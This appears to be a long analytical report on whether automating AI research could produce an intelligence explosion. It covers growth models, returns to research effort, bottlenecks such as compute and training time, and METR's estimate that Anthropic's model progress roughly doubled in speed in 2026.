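At that point, software would be 512 times as good as at the start, and progress that takes a year at today's speed would take about five weeks. If the equation still held, software quality would become infinite less than two months later, so the equation should not be relied on that far ahead.

The weakest part of the calculation is λ = 1.40. In Jones's model λ should not be above 1, because extra researchers are supposed to get in one another's way. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call this unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope their ratio is more reliable.

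But the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and β is 0.72, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. Software would also have to improve about 15-million-fold before progress became ten times as fast, and it might reach its limits first. So even someone who accepts the estimated returns can reasonably doubt the figure of a year and a half.

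In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate separately that full automation would suddenly enlarge the research workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low figure would be an enormous increase, and it would shorten the first doubling.

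Chan and colleagues also discuss why the estimated returns might be wrong. Compute grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements only help at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains when a model trains on a lot of compute and fairly small ones otherwise. Returns might therefore be lower than in the past if the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the returns. The estimates may also be too low if many mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, because they would then understate the value of intelligence.

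All of these calculations apply Jones's model far outside the conditions in which economists tested it, which were economies growing by a few percent a year. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Compute, data and the length of training runs might each slow automated research, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that a shortage of compute for experiments could bring all of their estimates below 1.

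### Before AI does all the research

Humans still do part of the work, so today's feedback loop is weaker than the one in these calculations. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, whether from more chips or better software, raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. At returns of 1, making software 2.7 times as efficient takes 2.7 times as much research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also make research 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from the first to the second would have to make the company's research about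 15% more productive.

The observed figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research also depends on things other than labour.

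They concluded that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself but that the loop was getting stronger. This conclusion is fragile because the 15% threshold assumes returns of exactly 1. If returns are 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the reported 9% would be enough to sustain acceleration. Two of the authors, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also predates METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

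An acceleration could start and then stall. If AI is good at improving only one part of the training process, the rest eventually accounts for almost all of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can improve only twofold, however many AI researchers work on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". If they are right, a few months of rising growth would be poor evidence about the next few years.

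### Improvement comes in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

Suppose *p* = 2, *k* = 1, *A* starts at 1, and time is measured in rounds of six months. In the continuous version of the equation, *A* becomes infinite after six months. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, *A* has only doubled by then. It reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three rounds, and is above three million after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each round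 adds a finite amount.

An asymptote is possible only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem says that ability becomes infinite by a definite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- the lengths of all the rounds, added together forever, come to a finite total;
- the gains from all the rounds, added together forever, exceed every limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Even enormous gains in every round don't produce an asymptote if the rounds shorten too slowly, but small or even shrinking gains can if the rounds shorten fast enough.

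The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a suitable example in 1985, long before Yudkowsky's similar story about chip designers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years, their total length grows without limit. Growth then has no asymptote, even though the doublings become arbitrarily short.

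Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around it, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. Improving the methods for a model's main training takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades. These times could become much shorter without reaching zero.

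The same point is also an objection to the calculation by Chan and colleagues. By the ninth doubling in their schedule, software quality doubles in about two weeks. If a round still took three months, each one would have to produce roughly six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, to stay on schedule.

### Growth that is fast but never infinite

Ord's result removes the asymptote, but growth can still be extremely fast. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years, and after that computers double in speed every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, but at a rate of about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers a path of this general shape plausible for AI. Growth would be faster than exponential while the rounds were getting shorter, become a very fast exponential once they could shrink no further, and level off when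 the system approached some limit on its ability.

This also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits a curve with a vertical asymptote and a curve without one equally well. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote without already knowing the form of the equation, since what happens after that period can always make up for what happened during it. He would count returns above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times as well.

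Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. If a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested, its time horizon would be infinite, though it might still lack creativity or learn slowly. Efficiency could also rise sharply without broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while the broader abilities that matter to the economy lag behind. This is close to Reed's argument that progress could explode only where results are easy to check.

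Returns below 1 would not rule out a fast takeoff either. As Ho and Whitfill note, the returns mainly determine what happens in the long run. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, the returns are 0.71 and *p* is 0.8, which is the fading case in the table above. If automation then increased the research workforce a hundredfold, progress would at first be ten times as fast, provided there was enough compute for experiments. Each doubling would still take longer than the last, which these models define as fizzling out. But ten doublings, enough to make software a thousand times as efficient, would take about a year instead of ten, and research would still be going two and a half times as fast as before automation.

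## What could hold automated research back

A company with millions of automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, people for any work that AI could not do, time for training runs to finish, and data to train the next model. A shortage of any of these could slow the company down, even if there were plenty of good ideas left to find.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of released models. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company has to choose between running more of them and running more experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

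If the stock of chips is fixed, extra researchers might make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully. Or they might just produce a longer queue of untested ideas. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

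$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight given to compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. Suppose that both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and that only the number of researchers grows. Research effort then rises by these factors:

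| σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

When research inputs are complements (σ below 1), research effort has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are, although the ceiling can be high. The model then produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would also eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

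Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at how companies' purchases changed with prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. Using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

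They then accounted for growth in model size. An experiment large enough to be informative about GPT-2 might reveal little about GPT-4. The input in the second version is therefore the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

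The two versions produce opposite results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a large experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as each unit got cheaper, which looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages, because experiments had to get so much bigger. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

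The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. Their first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. Even then, research effort could still rise roughly 300-fold if the inputs had equal weights.

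### Whether small experiments are enough

A company short of chips could run smaller experiments. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a one-time gain of this kind raises the ceiling without removing it. Research would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve the methods for doing so. Better software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

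However, some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with a simple model, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

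If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to a million does not raise capability unless *T* rises too. In the usual model, where capability is *A* × *T*, the same increase in *A* would raise capability ten-thousandfold.

But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If they couldn't get more chips, they would have a strong reason to do what university laboratories already do and look for methods that work in small training runs.

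By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in 2026, although its training compute was growing no faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The doubling does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

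Making more chips, or better ones, could ease a shortage. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. However, the loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the slowest.

### Work that AI cannot do

Thorstad's example, in which one slow tenth of a process limits the whole to ten times its old speed, is one case of a general rule. If a fraction *h* of the work still needs people and cannot go any faster, while AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

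$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part a thousand times as fast, research still goes only 9.9 times as fast. Automating nine-tenths of the remaining human work would then help far more, cutting the human share to 1% and raising the speed-up from 9.9 to 91.

The formula assumes that no amount of automated work can make up for missing human work, which is sometimes too strict. A team without a good judge of which ideas are promising might test more ideas instead. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them. He argues that these largely determine how much AI can do for any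 field, from cancer treatments to software design.

As AI improves, the share of the work that only humans can do should shrink, which should raise the ceiling. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by μ%. If μ were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement would cut a 10% share to 1%, and the ceiling in the formula above would rise from ten to a hundred.

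*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this race between automation and bottlenecks with several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research in all of them, so feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain one another. For illustration, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8%, and the same is true of chips. Each loop would fade by itself, because 0.8 is below 1. But if each 1% improvement in one also raises the rate of progress in the other by 0.3%, the combined figure is 1.1, and both accelerate.

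Davidson and colleagues used trends in AI progress to simulate the effects of automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated growth became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not overturn this result if automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

Much of the sceptics' disagreement is about that condition. Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter. GPT-6, for example, failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. The model of an explosion also includes hardware improvements, so it offers less support for one in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

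### Training runs and teamwork

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. A company with enough chips can train several models at once, but it still has to wait for the results of each run. What Ord calls the generation time therefore can't be shorter than a training run, unless the company finds a quicker way to improve its systems.

Developers could reduce the delay from long training runs by improving a model after its main run, which is called post-training, or by making training more efficient. If new algorithms needed only a quarter of the compute, a company could train a model as good as today's in about three weeks instead of three months. But it would be tempted to run the new algorithms for the full three months to get a better model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

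The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time is also limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology".

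An AI company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable values could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that a beam of light sent out at the Big Bang would still have crossed only a tiny fraction of it.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but keep only 100,000 usefully occupied, the others add nothing. What happens next depends on how fast that ceiling rises:

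- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, an explosion can go ahead as the standard models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

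Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

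Nobody knows where the ceiling is now. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the agents' results come from a single run and the agents may have used up the improvements that were easy for them to find. Trammell proposes a better test, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on such a problem for a fixed time, to show when additional agents start duplicating one another's work.

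### Data and quick feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write demonstrations for models to learn from, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. Much AI research can work similarly, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether the next model learns faster. But in biology, somebody usually has to run a physical experiment, which may be slow and expensive and still give an unclear answer.

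A shortage of data could therefore produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If biology lagged behind programming, people would have more time to prepare for biological dangers.

How serious the shortage is depends partly on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data. Some data work, such as filtering bad text out of the training set, helps only once. Other work, such as building practice problems for models, may be possible to automate. They also cite the opposing argument that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the data they already have. If that is right, data need not become a bottleneck.

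### How the limits combine

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the software loop by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research effort, the gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 6.5 points that come with a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. If the returns are 1 and each point adds 20% to research effort, the product is

$$1 \times 0.20 \times 6.5 = 1.3$$

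Progress accelerates because the product is above 1. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves the benefit of each point, the product falls to 0.65 and the acceleration fades. But if the returns were 1.9, the product would be about 1.2 even with the shortage, so progress would still accelerate. Whether a bottleneck stops an acceleration therefore depends on how strong the rest of the loop is, unless the bottleneck reduces one of the numbers almost to zero.

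The strengths of separate feedback loops add together. Better AI brings in money, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. If the software loop has a strength of 0.65 and this economic loop contributes 0.4, the total is 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. A single company can benefit from the economic loop long before AI changes the whole economy.

The economic loop has its own obstacles. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth in the last three years. In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors say they do not consider the evidence for any of the technical bottlenecks overwhelming.

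### Days or months

Scarce compute and unautomated work could both limit the speed of research, but takeoff could still be fast. A decade of progress would take one year at ten times today's pace, and a little over three years at three times. The limit would also rise as factories supplied more chips and AI learned to do more of the work, so it might only delay a faster takeoff. It would be permanent only if AI could never do some essential task, or if useful experiments always had to grow along with the largest models.

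Slow feedback in fields such as biology would mostly delay progress in those fields. Trouble coordinating AI researchers would only delay an explosion in Trammell's second case, but would prevent one in his third.

Training time is the best reason to doubt that a takeoff could last only days. To fit a three-month training run into three days, a company would have to train 30 times as fast. With the same chips, that requires about five doublings of software efficiency, which would take nearly two years at today's pace and more than two months at ten times that pace. A takeoff lasting days could therefore come only after months of acceleration, unless post-training an existing model was enough to produce it. Training time is a much weaker argument against a takeoff lasting months, since four three-month runs fit into a year and a company can keep improving each model while it trains the next.

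## How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI can make a researcher much faster without making progress much faster, because the researcher may still have to wait for chips and training runs. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures are uncertain, and deriving one from the other requires several assumptions.

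### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The figure of two comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave a small METR team benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and AI use. The team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

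Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. The team said a speedup nearer 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

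The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would exaggerate how much the company has sped up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more believable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

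METR then tried to work out the cause. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This figure led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

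For now, AI mostly assists with research that people direct. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff had seen "signs of life".

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

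Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

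Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true of the overall conclusion, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter most for predicting further acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the following year, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this an important part of the result. But METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether, for example, METR underestimated the shortage of chips for experiments.

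The redactions in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 changed the impression it gave readers. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

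METR disclosed some other reasons for caution. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

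### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She estimates, in three steps, that AI multiplies research labour by about ten (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

Cotra notes that models improve through better software as well as more training compute. Suppose each used to multiply effective compute by three every year, for a total of nine. Twice the pace means two years of growth in one year, or a factor of 81. If training compute still contributes only a factor of three, software has to contribute 27, which is three years of its earlier growth. So software progress must be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If software accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress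 instead of half, it must be 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

She next assumes that software progress depends about equally on labour and on compute for experiments. In the simple Cobb-Douglas model she uses, research effort is then proportional to the square root of labour when compute stays the same. Making software progress three times as fast therefore requires nine times as much labour, and a range of two to three for progress becomes four to nine for labour.

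Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have reached about ten after several months of this, but she calls the figure very uncertain and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day. That is usually a bigger gain than hiring nine more people for every researcher, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the valuable work of one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

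Small changes in METR's figure change the result a lot. The table below applies the first two steps to different estimates, assuming that software and training compute contributed equally to earlier progress and that AI-assisted labour caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
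| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Nothing in the first column would have surprised METR, so the range for labour is almost tenfold even if Cotra's model is right.

The square root is also uncertain, because the Cobb-Douglas model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of that elasticity ranged from about zero to 2.58. Tripling research effort would take about six times the labour if the elasticity were 2, and about 14 times if it were 0.8. At 0.5, research effort could at most double, however much labour was added. If AI really has sped up progress this much, very low values look less likely, but the others all remain possible.

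Cotra notes that her answer is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain, which makes the agreement less impressive. She also argues that it is reasonable to expect further acceleration by default, because better AI should speed up researchers even more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the feedback loop is strong enough to keep speeding up, and a single large increase in labour does not show that it is.

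### Where the loop looks stronger

Tom Davidson divides the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asks how much METR's assessment should change an observer's view of each stage.

He now thinks that better models add much more labour than he had believed. Benchmark scores rose by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he would have expected that to increase labour much less. He is more cautious about how much the added labour increases total effort, because a shortage of compute could still cap the acceleration.

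Part of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from something other than AI, which suggests that the same research effort was also improving models a little more than before.

This is a problem for sceptics who accept that Anthropic is progressing faster but deny that AI is the reason. If research effort did not increase, each unit of effort must have become more productive, which would also make an explosion more likely once AI supplied the effort. The only alternative Davidson allows is that hiring or compute for experiments might have grown much faster than before. The researcher who credited hiring would presumably favour that explanation. METR's confidence about compute concerns training, so it does not entirely rule out much faster growth in compute for experiments.

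Davidson concludes that an explosion is "far from inevitable" and that the evidence "could still go either way". He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that one is coming. But he points out that full automation would make AI progress much faster, even if progress did not keep accelerating.

### What the companies count

Anthropic also publishes figures about its own use of Claude, most of which measure how much work Claude does rather than how much faster the company makes progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and more than 90% in September. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025,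 and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The figures are unaudited, and Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

AI can write nearly all of the code without speeding up research much, if people would have written the same code nearly as quickly. The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level (a different baseline), but nobody thinks that Anthropic's models were improving 45 times as fast.

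In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI multiplied a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of research, so writing eight times as much code raises research output less than eightfold. For instance, if research output rose with the square root of the amount of code, it would be 2.8 times as high. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all gave a multiplier above two. One model allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and still gave a multiplier between 2.33 and 2.66.

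These results assume that the new code is as good as the old, and Kwa gives several reasons why it might not be. AI might use more than twice as many lines to do the same job, which in the square-root example would cut the uplift from 2.8 to below 2. Engineers might also be producing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much. Or they might enjoy making things with AI that don't help their research. On the other hand, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

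When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it said that its research and development as a whole had sped up by a factor "well short of" two. An uplift above two is compatible with that statement because research also needs compute, which Claude's code does not supply.

A more direct measure is the share of research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic estimated this at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude may also have started with the easiest work. METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training suggests this. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that runs coding AI, but this measures how much the company puts into AI assistance, not how much it gets out.

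Revenue can also be misleading. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The combined growth rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

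### Why people misjudge their own speed

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

In a trial from February to June 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. AI made the developers take about 20% longer, but after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

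The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is poor evidence of how useful they are now. It is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up. One possible reason is that waiting for an AI to write code takes less effort than writing it, and easier work may feel faster.

METR began repeating the trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but many people declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) therefore considered its estimate a likely lower bound on the real benefit. Self-reports, by contrast, probably exaggerate the benefit.

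People may also report accurately how much faster they work without showing how much more useful work they do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour, which would once have taken a week. The researcher worked about forty times as fast, but if only one chart was worth making, the gain in useful work is small. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to separate the two by asking about both "speed", the difference in how long tasks took, and "value", what the workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The survey also asked how much money people would accept to give up their AI tools and how much they actually spent on them. Spending is easier to verify than a feeling of being faster, though it may reflect the same feeling.

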